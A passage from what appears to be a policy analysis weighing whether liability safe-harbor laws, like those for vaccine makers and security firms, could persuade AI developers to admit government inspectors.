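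AI developers look much less like the vaccine makers. None of the leading companies has stopped selling chatbots because of lawsuits, and investors have valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. The nearest parallel is Character.AI, which stopped letting minors have open-ended chats after families sued.

Four laws are too few to show which of these factors matters most, because the threat, the protection and the conditions all differ from one law to the next. If security companies applied to DHS mainly to impress customers, a safe harbor for AI could fail even with much better legal protection. Finding out would require a comparison with similar companies that were not offered protection, and none of the four laws provides a good one. The sample also leaves out proposals that legislatures rejected, which may have failed because companies had no interest in them.

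These laws also don't show how much protection it would take to get inspectors into a developer's offices, since none of them traded protection for that kind of access. Two vaccine makers facing ruinous liability left the market, and the third got protection without having to offer officials anything new, so their experience doesn't show whether a developer in the same position would let inspectors in.
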